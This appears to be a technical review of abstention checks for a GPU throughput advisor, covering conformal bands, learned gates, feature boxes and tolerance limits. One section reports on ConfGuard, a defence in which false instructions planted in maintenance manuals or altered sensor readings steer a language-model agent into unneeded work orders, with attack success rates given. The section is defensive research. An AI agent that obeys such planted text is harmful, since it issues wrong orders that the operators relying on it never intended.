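Band width is a poor predictor of misses even in theory. If every 80% band had the right width for its input, wide and narrow bands would all miss 20% of the time, and the AUROC for predicting misses from width would be 0.5. The observed 0.38 suggests that the narrow bands were too narrow. This is a serious weakness for a scheduler that sets its width limit from the error tolerance, because the remaining silent failures are all band misses. The scheduler abstains on wide bands that would have contained the true value and acts on narrow bands that are too narrow.

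Rubi and Katz therefore train two gates along with the predictor. One learns from a loss that penalises interval misses and the other from errors in the point estimate, and the system answers only if both accept. The interval gate had an AUROC of 0.79 for misses. At an acceptance rate of about 70%, the median results were:

| | Width rule | Learned gates |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted cases with the outcome inside the interval | 88.7% | 94.6% |
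| Interval score (lower is better) | 2.25 | 1.40 |

The interval score adds the interval's width to a penalty for misses, which at a 95% target is 40 times the distance from the outcome to the interval. The gates scored better on all 18 datasets, although the intervals they accepted were a median 9.3% wider. To compare the selection methods alone, Rubi and Katz also ranked one model's predictions by a single learned gate, by interval width, and by the actual loss, which gives the best possible ranking. On the interval score, the gate closed a median of 87% of the gap between ranking by width and the best possible ranking.

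The advantage varied a lot across datasets. On the video transcoding dataset, which is closer to a cluster's workload than most of the others, 97.4% of accepted outcomes were inside their intervals under the width rule and 98.2% with the gates. The single gate also gained little on datasets where the spread of errors was about the same for all inputs, such as the power plant dataset.

A learned gate is harder to add to an existing advisor than these results may suggest. SelPI trains the gates and the predictor together, with a separate model for each acceptance rate. When Rubi and Katz instead added a gate to an already trained model, performance was a median 5.6% worse than with joint training, and worse on 15 of the 18 datasets. A gradient-boosted advisor like OmniPilot would probably need this kind of add-on gate.

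### Disagreement among neighbours or novelty

An operator may hope that a wide band means an unfamiliar request. Srivastava and Kassetty tested the equivalent idea in their experiment on how readily molecules dissolve in fats. They measured each test molecule's novelty as its dissimilarity to the closest molecule in the fitting data, and its local label variance as how much the measured values differed among its ten closest neighbours in those data.

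Band width had a rank correlation of 0.31 with local label variance and 0.18 with novelty. Controlling for label variance reduced the correlation with novelty to 0.07, while controlling for novelty reduced the correlation with label variance only to 0.25. So the bands were wide mainly where similar molecules had different values, and novelty mattered much less. The two causes are hard to separate completely because novel molecules have less similar neighbours and so tend to have higher label variance.

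For a scheduler, the corresponding case is a group of similar past runs with very different throughputs, perhaps because other users' jobs were competing for the same hardware. The band for such a workload may be wide even if the advisor has data from many runs of it. The band may also be narrow for a new kind of workload if the nearest past runs happen to have similar throughputs. In the molecular data, emphasizing label variance over novelty was unhelpful, since error size was more closely related to novelty (0.22) than to label variance (0.16).

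The study also tested whether removing molecules with wide bands leads to better choices. From 832 candidates, Srivastava and Kassetty selected the 124 with the highest predictions and counted how many were hits, meaning that their measured value was at or above the 80th percentile of the fitting data. They then repeated the selection after removing the fifth of the candidates with the highest score on each measure of doubt:

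| Selection method | Share of selected molecules that were hits |
|---|---|
| Highest predictions, no gate | 61.5% |
| Remove the widest bands first | 59.1% |
| Remove the most novel molecules first | 60.7% |
| Rank by the lower end of the band | 44.4% |

Removing molecules with wide bands made the selection slightly worse. Across 20 combinations of batch size and share removed, it was significantly worse than with no gate in 16 and significantly better in none. Removing novel molecules helped in three combinations, all with small batches, and hurt in ten. The study did not correct for testing so many combinations, so the three improvements may be due to chance.

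The poor result for the lower end of the band shows that cautious ranking can be the wrong choice. Zheng and Jin show that choosing the option with the best worst case is optimal for someone who wants the highest guaranteed utility. The chemists in this example want as many hits as possible, and the same caution gives them fewer.

The selection task differs somewhat from abstention because it had to fill all 124 places, so each promising molecule that the gate removed was replaced by one with a lower prediction. A scheduler would be in the same position if it dropped configurations with wide bands and recommended the best of the rest. If it instead abstains on the whole request, the result depends on the fallback, which this experiment doesn't test.

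### Where width is still useful

None of these experiments involved a scheduler, and OmniPilot bases its low-confidence label on the feature box, regardless of the band's width. The results still give some reasons to keep a width check. In the molecular study, 41% of the molecules whose bands were in the widest tenth were also in the quarter with the largest errors, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Width was therefore a weak but real signal of error, even though it didn't improve the selection of hits.

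Abstaining on wide intervals also worked better than abstaining when models disagree, a common way to look for unfamiliar inputs that takes more compute. Rubi and Katz trained five models on each dataset and compared abstaining where their point predictions disagreed most with abstaining where their intervals were widest. On 18 of 20 datasets, including two of images, using interval width left smaller point errors among the accepted cases.

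The width check also adds almost no work. An advisor that reports conformal bands has already computed both ends, so the check needs no other model or benchmark runs, only a limit on the width. It is a reasonable first filter for predictions too vague to act on, but a narrow band does not show that the request resembles the training data.

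## Abstaining when a value falls outside the band

The width and overlap rules use only the bands. An operator can also compare a band with another value, such as a measured throughput or another program's estimate, and overrule the advisor or the other program when that value falls outside the band. The uses of this check depend on where the value comes from and when it arrives.

### The band as a test

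Checking whether a value lies outside a conformal band is the same as running a statistical test. The test uses a conformal p-value, which measures how unusual the value would be given the model's past errors. If the value's score is $R$ and there are $n$ calibration scores,

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as large as } R}{n+1}$$

A value lies outside a band with miss rate $\alpha$ exactly when its p-value is at most $\alpha$. The band ends at the $k$-th smallest calibration score, so a value outside it has at most $n-k$ calibration scores at least as large as its own. Its p-value is therefore at most $(n-k+1)/(n+1)$, and the rounding in $k$ keeps this at or below $\alpha$. A value inside the band has at least $n-k+1$ such scores, so its p-value is above $\alpha$.

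Suppose an advisor predicts 1,000 tokens per second and its errors on nine calibration runs were 10, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80, 90, 120 and 200. For an 80% band, $k = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$, so the offset is the eighth-smallest error, 120, and the band runs from 880 to 1,120.

| Value | Error | Calibration errors at least as large | p-value | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 100 | 2 | 3/10 = 0.3 | inside |
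| 1,150 | 150 | 1 | 2/10 = 0.2 | outside |
| 1,250 | 250 | 0 | 1/10 = 0.1 | outside |

The p-value shrinks as the value moves further outside the band, but it can't fall below $1/(n+1)$. With nine calibration runs that minimum is 0.1, so a value of 5,000 would also get 0.1.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses these p-values to detect cases from a different distribution than the calibration data. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) notes that for cases from the same distribution, the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, the band's miss rate. In the example, the check would raise a false alarm on at most one familiar job in five.

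### Which value to compare

The advisor's own prediction can't serve directly, because it lies at the centre of the simplest conformal band and has a p-value of 1. That leaves three possibilities:

| Value | When it is available | What a rejection can still change |
|---|---|---|
| A measured outcome | After the job has started | Whether to stop the job, and whether to trust the advisor on later ones |
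| A proposal from another component | Before launch | Whether the proposal goes ahead |
| The advisor's prediction, scored against similar past cases | Before launch | Whether the advisor answers |

### Measured outcomes

Measuring the outcome is the most direct way to check a prediction, but by then the job is already using the GPUs. If an operator stops the job, it has to queue and start up again, so the operator may reasonably leave a slow job running.

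The measurement must also be of the same quantity the advisor predicted. Balamurugan and Bush found that average power on their cluster was 132 watts over whole jobs but 189 watts once they excluded start-up. A whole-job average could therefore fall outside a band calibrated on power during serving even though nothing was wrong. Low throughput might also be caused by other users' jobs on the same machine rather than a poor prediction.

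Liu, Giridhara and Sabek (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Verifiable Learned Query Optimization*, try to catch slow database queries before they run. A database can answer the same query with many plans, each a sequence of steps for reading and joining tables. Learned optimizers choose good plans on average, but occasionally choose a bad one that can take 100 times as long. Most of their experiments use Balsa, an optimizer that builds a plan step by step and predicts a latency at each step.

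Liu and colleagues first put a conformal band around each predicted latency, using the gap between predicted and measured latency on past queries. For Balsa's three most common kinds of step, the 90% band extended about 3,056 milliseconds on either side of the prediction, which makes it of little use to someone who needs an answer within two seconds.

For the violation check, they calibrate a separate offset, $C$, on how far the actual latency of past queries exceeded the estimate made from a partly built plan. While Balsa is building a new plan, the system continues only if

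$$\text{estimated latency} + C < \text{limit}$$

If the check fails, the system discards the plan and PostgreSQL's conventional optimizer makes a new one. The check compares a predicted range with a limit, like the threshold version of the overlap rule, and finishes before the query starts. Liu and colleagues call this runtime verification, but it uses measured latencies only for calibration.

With a limit of 1,000 milliseconds, three of the 30 test queries passed the check and then exceeded the limit. With a limit of 2,000 milliseconds, one did. These results are consistent with the 90% target, but 30 queries are too few to test it closely.

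With the 2,000-millisecond limit, the system flagged ten queries. PostgreSQL's plans were faster for seven of them and reduced their combined latency by 22%, or about 12 seconds. For the other three, Balsa's discarded plans were faster, although they also broke the limit. The 22% saving excludes the time lost on those three. A correct alarm can therefore still lead to a worse result if the fallback is slower.

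Interval coverage also fell below its target when the workload changed. Liu and colleagues calibrated 80% bands on one set of queries and tested them on another, where interval coverage was about 62%. They then widened the bands to allow for an estimated shift in the distribution of scores, which brought interval coverage back to about 80%. The estimated shift was 0.07, which in theory limits the fall in interval coverage to about 7 percentage points. The actual fall was 18 points, so the estimate was too low, and the same correction might not be enough on another workload.

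### Proposals from another component

A band can also check a different system, provided that system can't influence the band. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) applies this idea to a language-model agent that schedules machine maintenance. The agent reads sensor data, looks up procedures in manuals and issues work orders. An attacker might plant false instructions in a manual, so ConfGuard computes its band from the sensor data alone. The band is a range for the machine's remaining life. In the main experiments, on simulated jet engines, it extends 27.9 operating cycles on either side of the prediction.

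Checking that the agent's stated remaining life falls inside the band isn't enough. Arunkumar and colleagues give an example in which the band runs from 42.1 to 97.9 cycles and a planted service bulletin tells the agent to replace the part immediately. The agent truthfully reports a remaining life of 70 cycles, which is inside the band, but orders the unnecessary work anyway.

ConfGuard therefore compares decisions. A fixed rule converts the band into one of three:

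- If the upper end is below 25 cycles, maintain now.
- If the lower end is above 60 cycles, take no action.
- Otherwise, inspect.

Here the rule gives "inspect", so ConfGuard rejects the agent's order for immediate maintenance. The agent gets one more attempt, and if that fails too, the decision goes to a person.

The same problem could arise on a cluster. An AI agent might correctly state that a model will produce 1,150 tokens per second on one A100 and then request four H100s. Checking the throughput figure would miss this mismatch, but comparing the requested configuration with the one the bands support would catch it.

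When the language model Qwen3-14B was the agent and had only a defensive prompt, planted text produced the attacker's intended decision in 29% of attacked cases. With the decision check, this happened in none of 300. Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge that the zero is guaranteed, because they define a successful attack as a departure from the rule and the check rejects every departure. The result shows that the software implements the rule correctly. Attacks on other parts of the work order, such as the part number, succeeded 18% of the time with or without the check.

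Even in clean cases, where nobody was attacking it, the agent departed from the rule 41% of the time, mostly by ordering an inspection when the rule called for something more definite. ConfGuard sent 8% of clean decisions to a person, all because of a separate check on the sensor-based prediction. Without the second attempt, it would have sent 46%.

### The model's own prediction

*Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (Wang, Lenihan and Wang, 2025) presents Prom, a tool that checks a model's prediction against past cases. The paper tests Prom on 13 models for five tasks. One task, predicting whether a program will run faster on a CPU or a GPU, closely resembles a scheduler's. The others are combining GPU threads, vectorizing loops, finding security flaws and predicting the speed of neural-network code.

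Most of these models assign a probability to each option and pick the most likely. Prom gives each prediction two scores:

- **Credibility** is a p-value for the chosen option. Suppose the model picks the GPU with a probability of 0.6, which gives a score of $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$. If only 2 of 50 calibration cases where the GPU was correct had a score that high, credibility is 2/50, or 0.04.
- **Confidence** depends on how many options remain plausible. It is highest when there is exactly one, and lower when there are several or none.

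A prediction fails if both scores are below a threshold. Prom repeats this test with four ways of measuring how poorly an option fits, then decides by majority vote whether to reject the prediction. The vote worked better than any of the four measures alone.

In larger calibration sets, Prom also uses only the half of the cases most similar to the new input. It shrinks each calibration score more the farther that case is from the input. An input far from all past cases therefore tends to look strange, because its score is compared with scores close to zero. But Prom doesn't shrink the new input's score in the same way, and its p-value formula omits the added 1. The rank argument therefore no longer applies, so the threshold is a tunable setting and doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate.

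When a model predicts a number, as a throughput advisor does, the score is the prediction's error, which can't be calculated until the true value is known. Prom substitutes the average outcome of the three most similar calibration cases for the true value and measures how far the prediction is from that average. A boosted-tree model whose predictions stay flat outside its training range may agree closely with the nearest past cases even when all of them are a poor guide to the new one. Only the distance adjustment could then flag the prediction.

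To test Prom, Wang and colleagues gave the models programs from unfamiliar benchmark suites or code newer than their training data. They counted a choice in the optimization tasks as a misprediction if it performed at least 20% worse than the best option, and a prediction of code speed if it was off by at least 20%. On average, Prom caught 96% of mispredictions, and 86% of the predictions it rejected were mispredictions. The paper also reports a false-positive rate of 14%, which equals the share of rejected predictions that were accurate. The share of accurate predictions that Prom rejected is a different measure.

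Prom did poorly on the task most like scheduling, choosing between CPU and GPU, although the averages don't show it. It caught every misprediction, but only 58% of its accept-or-reject decisions were right, so the other 42% must all have been needless rejections. The reported F1 score, which combines the share of mispredictions caught with the share of rejections that were justified, was 0.74. Since Prom caught every misprediction, this score means that about 59% of its rejections were justified and 41% were not. That 41% of rejections amounts to 42% of all predictions, so Prom must have rejected nearly everything. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak result to there being only two options, which makes the model's probabilities less informative.

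The results on security flaws are also hard to interpret because the models were right only 12.5% to 15.6% of the time on newer code. A check that rejected every prediction would have caught all the mistakes, and about 86% of its rejections would have been correct. Prom's most relevant success was on code-speed predictions, where it caught 95% of mispredictions and all its rejections were justified. That experiment used one prediction model, tested on three variants of a single neural network.

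### One miss and several

Because an 80% band misses one familiar job in five, a single miss is weak evidence of a fault, but repeated misses are stronger. If misses are independent and each has a probability of 0.2, the chance that three given jobs in a row all miss is

$$0.2^3 = 0.008$$

This probability applies to three jobs chosen in advance. An operator who watches 1,000 healthy jobs and reacts to any three misses in a row should expect about six false alarms. Counting misses over a longer period also catches faults that don't produce an unbroken run. Among 20 independent jobs, the probability of nine or more misses is about 1%.

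Independence is doubtful, because all the jobs share one calibration set, and an unusually easy set makes misses more likely on every one of them. Bates and colleagues show that p-values sharing a set of $n$ calibration scores have a correlation of $1/(n+2)$. This is small for any pair of jobs but matters more over a run. The table compares a band that misses exactly 20% of the time with one calibrated on 19 runs, which misses 20% of the time on average:

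| Misses in a row | Miss rate exactly 20% | 19 calibration runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.13% |

Standard ways of combining p-values can fail for the same reason. Bates and colleagues examine Fisher's method, which sums the logarithms of the p-values and assumes they are independent. With a large calibration set and three times as many new cases, a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 20.5% of the time.

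Related jobs can also miss their bands together, for example when a storage system they depend on is slow for an afternoon. Such dependence can badly distort a false-alarm rate, as ConfGuard's check on the sensor-based prediction shows. The check examines overlapping windows of sensor data, with consecutive windows sharing 29 of their 30 cycles. When Arunkumar and colleagues calibrated one version as though the windows were exchangeable, it rejected 14% of clean windows, against a target of 5%. Calibrating on each engine's whole history reduced this to 3.4%, but that approach needs at least 19 separate histories for a 5% target. A cluster operator could similarly calibrate on whole days or groups of related jobs.

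### When the band itself is wrong

All of these checks assume that the band is more trustworthy than the value being checked, which may not be true for an unfamiliar input. Balamurugan and Bush asked OmniPilot to predict the throughput of Qwen2.5-7B with a context length of 16,000 tokens, longer than any in its fitting data. The band ran from 8,669 to 17,815 tokens per second, but the measured throughput was 24,167. A check against the band before the run would have rejected an almost perfect estimate of 24,000. A check on the measured outcome would have raised an alarm about a job running faster than expected, so a rule for stopping jobs should act only on misses in the harmful direction.

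ConfGuard shows that enforcing a wrong band can be worse than having no check. Arunkumar and colleagues altered the sensor readings so that healthy engines appeared close to failure. With only the defensive prompt, the attack led to harmful decisions in 54% of cases. The share stayed that low partly because the agent sometimes ordered a harmless inspection instead of immediate maintenance. Once added, the decision check rejected those inspections because they conflicted with the corrupted band, and the harmful share rose to 88%.

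Adding the check on the sensor-based prediction lowered it to 12%. Besides the band, that check uses the fact that an engine's remaining life can't increase and falls by at most one cycle per cycle of use, so a sudden drop in the prediction is suspicious. In a separate comparison on the same kind of attack, the check left 0.6% of healthy windows with a false maintenance order, compared with 23.5% for a width rule. Throughput has no comparable physical rule, since it can change sharply when a user asks for a longer context or a different GPU, so a scheduler needs another way to tell whether its band applies to the request.

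## The feature box and its false alarms

A feature box tests the request without using the prediction or its band. The advisor abstains if any feature of the request lies outside that feature's range in the fitting data.

Chemists use the same check when they predict the properties of new molecules. A model's applicability domain is the range of inputs where they expect it to be reliable. *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) explains the term. The chemistry software library *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) offers 11 ways to define that range, including the box.

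### The algorithm

1. At fitting time, store the minimum and maximum of each numerical feature.
2. For each categorical feature, such as the model family or GPU type, store the list of values in the fitting data.
3. When a request arrives, compare each numerical feature with its range and each categorical feature with its list.
4. If any comparison fails, abstain and report which feature failed, for example "concurrency 5,000, highest measured 1,000".

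Building the box takes one pass through the data. With seven numerical features, the advisor stores 14 numbers and makes at most 14 comparisons per request. Changing a feature's units or taking its logarithm doesn't change which requests fall inside the box, because both preserve the order of the values.

Some features describe the request and others describe the configuration. If the context length is out of range, every configuration's prediction is in doubt and the advisor should abstain altogether. If only the eight-GPU option is out of range, the advisor can drop that option and rank the rest.

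Categorical features need a stored list of known values because a range check can miss new ones. OmniPilot's model has a column for each of nine model families, containing 1 for models in that family and 0 for all others. A model from a tenth family has 0 in all nine columns, which is within each column's range of 0 to 1, so a range check would accept it. Comparing the family's name with the stored list catches the new family.

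The check needs no measured outcome for the new request, so it can run before launch. It also doesn't use the model's estimate of its uncertainty, which is an advantage with boosted trees. Balamurugan and Bush fit the ends of OmniPilot's bands with such trees, so the bands, like the predictions, stay constant beyond the range of the fitting data. Other things equal, a rule based on band width therefore can't distinguish a request far outside that range from one at its edge. OmniPilot's feature box covers seven quantities.

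### How often the box rejects a familiar request

A false alarm is an abstention on a request from the same distribution as the fitting data. The rank argument behind conformal bands also bounds the false-alarm rate.

Take the $n$ fitting values of one continuous feature and the value in a new request. If these $n+1$ values are exchangeable and all different, the new one is equally likely to have any rank. It lies outside the stored range only if it is the smallest or the largest, so

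$$P(\text{outside the range}) = \frac{2}{n+1}$$

With $d$ features, the box rejects the request if at least one value is a new extreme. The chance of at least one such event is no more than the sum of their separate chances:

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2d}{n+1}$$

If all seven of OmniPilot's features are treated as continuous, the limit for its 460 runs is 14/461, or about 3%. Repeated values can only lower the false-alarm rate, because a value equal to the stored maximum is still inside the range. Correlated features can lower it too. If the runs fell in the same order on all seven features, one run would have all seven maximums, and the rate would be the same as for a single feature.

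The box needs no held-out runs, unlike a conformal band. It uses only the inputs and treats them all alike, so the rank argument applies directly to the fitting data.

The limit grows with every feature the developer adds. Medical laboratories have the same problem when they compare a patient's results with normal ranges. *Comparison of Univariate and Multivariate Reference Interval Methods* explains that a healthy person has a 5% chance of falling outside the range on each test, so the chance of at least one false positive rises with the number of tests. For 20 independent tests, that chance is 64%.

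For a categorical feature, under exchangeability, the chance that a new request has an unseen value is the expected share of the $n+1$ cases whose value occurs only once among them. This share is small for GPU types but could be large for a feature such as user name, since many names may occur only once. A box that included user names would reject every new user.

### Counting cells instead of runs

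The 3% figure comes from counting all 460 runs as separate evidence. But ten runs from one workload cell provide only one value of context length, even if they cover several GPU types.

The figure is still correct for a new run drawn at random from the same pool, because many such runs would repeat an existing cell and fall inside the box automatically. It doesn't apply to a request from a new cell. For that, the cells have to be the units. With OmniPilot's 65 cells that had several configurations to compare, the limit becomes

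$$\frac{2 \times 7}{65+1} = \frac{14}{66} \approx 21\%$$

Including cells with only one configuration would lower this somewhat. To guarantee at most 5%, a developer would need 279 exchangeable cells.

Even the 21% figure assumes that the new cell is exchangeable with the old ones. That may not hold for a designed benchmark grid, because developers choose the grid's values and users choose the requests. Suppose a grid tests concurrencies of 100, 500 and 1,000. If half of all requests have a concurrency below 100, the box rejects at least half of all requests, however many benchmark runs or cells the grid contains. If every request stays between 100 and 1,000, the box never rejects one for its concurrency.

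In cross-validation with whole cells held out, OmniPilot gave 8 of 261 predictions (3%) the low-confidence label. This rate matches the limit for 460 runs only by coincidence, since the test used new cells, for which the limit is at least 21%. The rate was probably low because cells on a grid share values. If several cells have the longest context length, leaving one out doesn't shrink the box. The result is weak evidence about requests that users choose freely.

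### Trimming the box

A developer may want a smaller box that ignores the most extreme fitting values. If the developer drops the $k$ lowest and $k$ highest values of a feature, its range runs from the $(k+1)$-th smallest to the $(k+1)$-th largest. An exchangeable new value lies outside when it ranks among the $k+1$ lowest or $k+1$ highest of all $n+1$ values, so the limit for $d$ features becomes

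$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \frac{2d(k+1)}{n+1}$$

For seven features, the limits are:

| Values dropped at each end | 460 exchangeable runs | 65 exchangeable cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 21% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 42% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 64% |

The developer could drop a few extremes from 460 exchangeable runs with little harm, but with only 65 cells, dropping even one at each end could make the advisor reject up to two in five familiar requests.

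### Tolerance limits

Statisticians developed boxes of this kind in the 1940s to describe where most of a population lies. Samuel Wilks introduced tolerance limits after a question about how to give guarantees for mass-produced parts. His limits for one measurement run between two ranked sample values, as a trimmed range does. Abraham Wald extended them to boxes with sides parallel to the axes, and John Tukey later allowed other shapes. *Multivariate spacings based on data depth* (2008) reviews this history.

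This work also addresses a weakness in the limits above, which are averages over all the fitting sets a developer might have collected. *Conditional predictive inference for stable algorithms* (2018) distinguishes regions that contain a stated share of the population on average from regions that contain it with a stated confidence. In *Reference range* (2020), Liu, Bretz and Cortina-Borja argue against using some intervals of the first kind to decide which patients' results are atypical, because these intervals have a substantial chance of containing less than the stated share.

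The difference is large even for one feature. For independent values, the chance that more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the population lies outside the untrimmed range is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n + n\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{n-1}$$

With 39 fitting values, the average false-alarm rate is 2/40, or 5%. But there is a 41% chance that the developer's particular range has a rate above 5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%, the developer needs 93 values. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) notes that Wilks's limits are often wider than necessary, because they can only move from one sample value to the next.

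*The Building Blocks of Classical Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing Procedures* (Holcombe, 2025) describes how Tukey's approach handles several features. To build a box, a developer finds the run with the lowest value of one feature, cuts off everything below that value and sets the run aside. The developer then does the same at the upper end, using only the runs that are left, and repeats both steps for each remaining feature. Every cut removes one "statistically equivalent block". With $n$ independent runs there are $n+1$ such blocks, and each contains $1/(n+1)$ of the population on average.

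A box with $d$ features needs $2d$ cuts, so its average false-alarm rate is exactly $2d/(n+1)$. The ordinary box uses the extremes of all the runs, so it is at least as large and its rate can't be higher. Holcombe also gives the distribution of the share cut off, which is Beta$(2d,\, n+1-2d)$. For seven features, there is about a 5% chance that this share exceeds 30% with 65 independent cells, or about 4.5% with 460 independent runs. Before computers were common, developers could read such limits from the graphs in Murphy's *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (1948), which covered samples of up to 500.

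Holcombe warns that these results may not hold if someone chooses the cuts after looking at the data. A developer should therefore decide which features to check and how many extremes to drop before seeing which runs would fall outside the box.

### Learning a rectangle

Computer scientists arrived at the same box from a different problem, that of locating a hidden rectangle from points labelled as inside or outside it. The standard solution is the smallest rectangle that contains all the inside points. Floyd and Warmuth (1995), in *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, point out that in two dimensions the learner needs to keep only four of these points: the leftmost, rightmost, top and bottom. *Bounded Memory Active Learning through Enriched Queries* (2021) gives the equivalent for $d$ features, where at most $2d$ points are enough.

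The false-alarm limit also follows from considering the smallest box around all $n+1$ requests, including the new one. At most $2d$ requests are needed to fix the sides of this box, and the new request lies outside the box around the others only if it is one of them. Under exchangeability, the new request is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so the chance of a false alarm is at most $2d/(n+1)$.

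The usual textbook proof is looser. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes, places a strip along the inside of each of the hidden rectangle's four sides, with each strip containing a share $\varepsilon/4$ of the population. If at least one sample point lands in every strip, the learned rectangle misses at most $\varepsilon$. With $d$ features there are $2d$ strips, and the chance that $n$ independent points leave at least one of them empty is at most

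$$2d\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{2d}\right)^n$$

For 460 independent runs and seven features, this bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 17%. The calculation with equivalent blocks gives a limit of 4.5% at the same confidence.

In the rectangle problem, the learned box always lies inside the hidden one, so its only mistakes are false alarms, in which it rejects a point it should accept. Limiting false alarms therefore limits all mistakes. This is not guaranteed for an advisor, because the requests it predicts well need not form a box. It may predict badly in [an empty region](#) between the stored limits.

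The false-alarm limit therefore does not indicate how many bad predictions the box catches. A box wide enough to accept every request would raise no false alarms, but it would also catch no bad predictions.

The limit also covers only familiar requests, not needless abstentions on unfamiliar ones. When Balamurugan and Bush left each model family out of fitting in turn, the average error in predicted throughput was 14% for Llama 3 and 126% for Phi. A check on family names would reject both, even though many of the Llama 3 predictions might be usable.

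### Outliers and missing features

A single run can greatly widen the box. Suppose every fitting run has a concurrency of at most 1,000, except one at 5,000. The box then accepts a request for 3,000, although no run is near it. This happens whether the run at 5,000 was a genuine test or a typing error.

OmniPilot's benchmark data have a similar imbalance. The models range from 0.5 to 46.7 billion parameters, but 51 of the 65 cells use models with 3 to 9 billion. Only two cells use models with 10 to 23 billion, yet a range from minimum to maximum would accept any model of that size. Balamurugan and Bush describe their measured range as 3 to 9 billion.

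Trimming can remove an outlier only if the developer drops whole cells. If the outlying cell contains six runs at a concurrency of 5,000, dropping one of them leaves the limit at 5,000. Trimming a fixed number from each end also removes good data from the end with no outlier. *Smallest Nonparametric Tolerance Regions* (Di Bucchianico, Einmahl and Mushkudiani, 2001) instead uses the smallest region that contains a chosen number of points. A box chosen this way tends to exclude isolated points wherever they are.

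A missing feature causes the opposite problem, because the box can't detect a change that the advisor doesn't record. OmniPilot has no features for the internal settings of vLLM, the software that runs the language models. If a user changes one of these settings and throughput halves, the request's features stay the same, so it remains inside the box and gets the same prediction.

Balamurugan and Bush recommend adding a feature before collecting data in which it varies. When they removed the feature for numerical precision, the throughput error for the 8-bit format FP8 rose from 3.88% to 7.36%, while the error for 16-bit weights didn't change. A box without that feature also couldn't flag the first request for a new precision.

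The box can use a feature that is useless for prediction. All of OmniPilot's benchmark runs used vLLM version 0.11.2, so the model can't learn how the version affects throughput. But if the developer stores the version as a categorical feature, the box will flag the first request that uses a different version. Adding numerical features has a greater drawback, since with 65 cells each one raises the upper limit on the false-alarm rate by about three percentage points.

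## Unfamiliar inputs that lie inside the box

A feature box tests each feature separately, so it accepts any combination of values that are each within range. If the fitting runs follow a pattern, many of these combinations will be unlike anything in the data.

### Empty corners

Suppose a developer benchmarks a model at context lengths that double from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. To keep the cache from filling up, the developer halves the concurrency each time, from 320 requests down to 10. If every request fills its context, each run needs cache space for 320,000 tokens.

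The box covers 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and 10 to 320 concurrent requests. A new request for 32,000 tokens at a concurrency of 320 passes both range tests, but it needs space for about 10.2 million tokens, 32 times as many as any run needed.

A developer who expects this problem can add the product of context length and concurrency to the box as another feature, and its range test then rejects the request. This works only for combinations the developer thinks of, and each added feature raises the upper bound on false alarms.

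The amount of empty space depends on the correlation. If the data for two features fill an ellipse, its share of the smallest box around it is

$$\frac{\pi}{4}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the features. With a correlation of −0.9, the data fill 34% of the box.

The share of the box that the data fill shrinks quickly as the number of features grows, even if the features are uncorrelated. Data that fill a ball take up 79% of the box in two dimensions, 16% in five and 3.7% in seven, the number of features in OmniPilot's box. If every pair of the seven features has a correlation of 0.5, the share falls to 0.9%. The empty space matters only if users send requests that fall in it, but the box check can't flag those requests.

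### Convex hulls and many features

An obvious remedy is to replace the box with the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the past runs. In two dimensions, a rubber band stretched around the runs would trace the hull's outline. A request lies inside the hull if it is a weighted average of past runs, with weights that are at least zero and add up to one. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes how to check this with linear programming.

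In the example, the hull excludes the corner at 32,000 tokens and 320 requests, but it includes the midpoint between the two most extreme runs, at 16,500 tokens and 165 requests, which needs 8.5 times as much cache space as any run. Unlike a box, the hull also depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the six runs lie on a straight line, so the hull has no area and excludes almost every input.

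With many features, nearly all familiar inputs fall outside the hull too. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball. When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only if there are more than roughly $2^{d/2}/d$ existing points. For 100 dimensions, that is about 11 trillion points.

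They also tested image datasets, using a few random combinations of the pixel values as features. With 50,000 training images of handwritten digits, the hull contained 83% of test images at 10 features, 12% at 20 and none at 30. If the test images are exchangeable with the training images, a box with 30 features would reject at most 60/50,001 of them, or about 0.1%. Adding features therefore makes a hull reject more familiar inputs, while a box keeps accepting nearly all of them but encloses more empty space.

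A model can still predict well when an input is outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues point out that successful image classifiers nearly always work outside it. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that test images fell outside the hull but much closer to it than random data would. An input's distance from the data can therefore be more informative than whether it lies inside the hull.

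### Finer checks

| Check | What it stores | What it catches | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box per cluster | Two limits per feature for each cluster | Gaps between clusters | Small clusters cause false alarms |
| Convex hull | The outermost runs | Empty corners | Accepts holes in the data; rejects too much with many features |
| Mahalanobis distance | The features' means, variances and correlations | Combinations that go against the correlations | Treats the data as a single ellipse |
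| Nearest-neighbour distance | Every run | Holes of any shape | Depends on how the developer scales the features |
| Density model | Every run and a smoothing width | Holes and sparsely covered regions | Rejects rare inputs that the model predicts well |

**Boxes per cluster.** Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) give an example with five points in two clusters in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*. They divide the single box around all five points into 25 cells. Separate boxes for the two clusters touch only seven of those cells (28%) and fill 12.5% of the single box's area.

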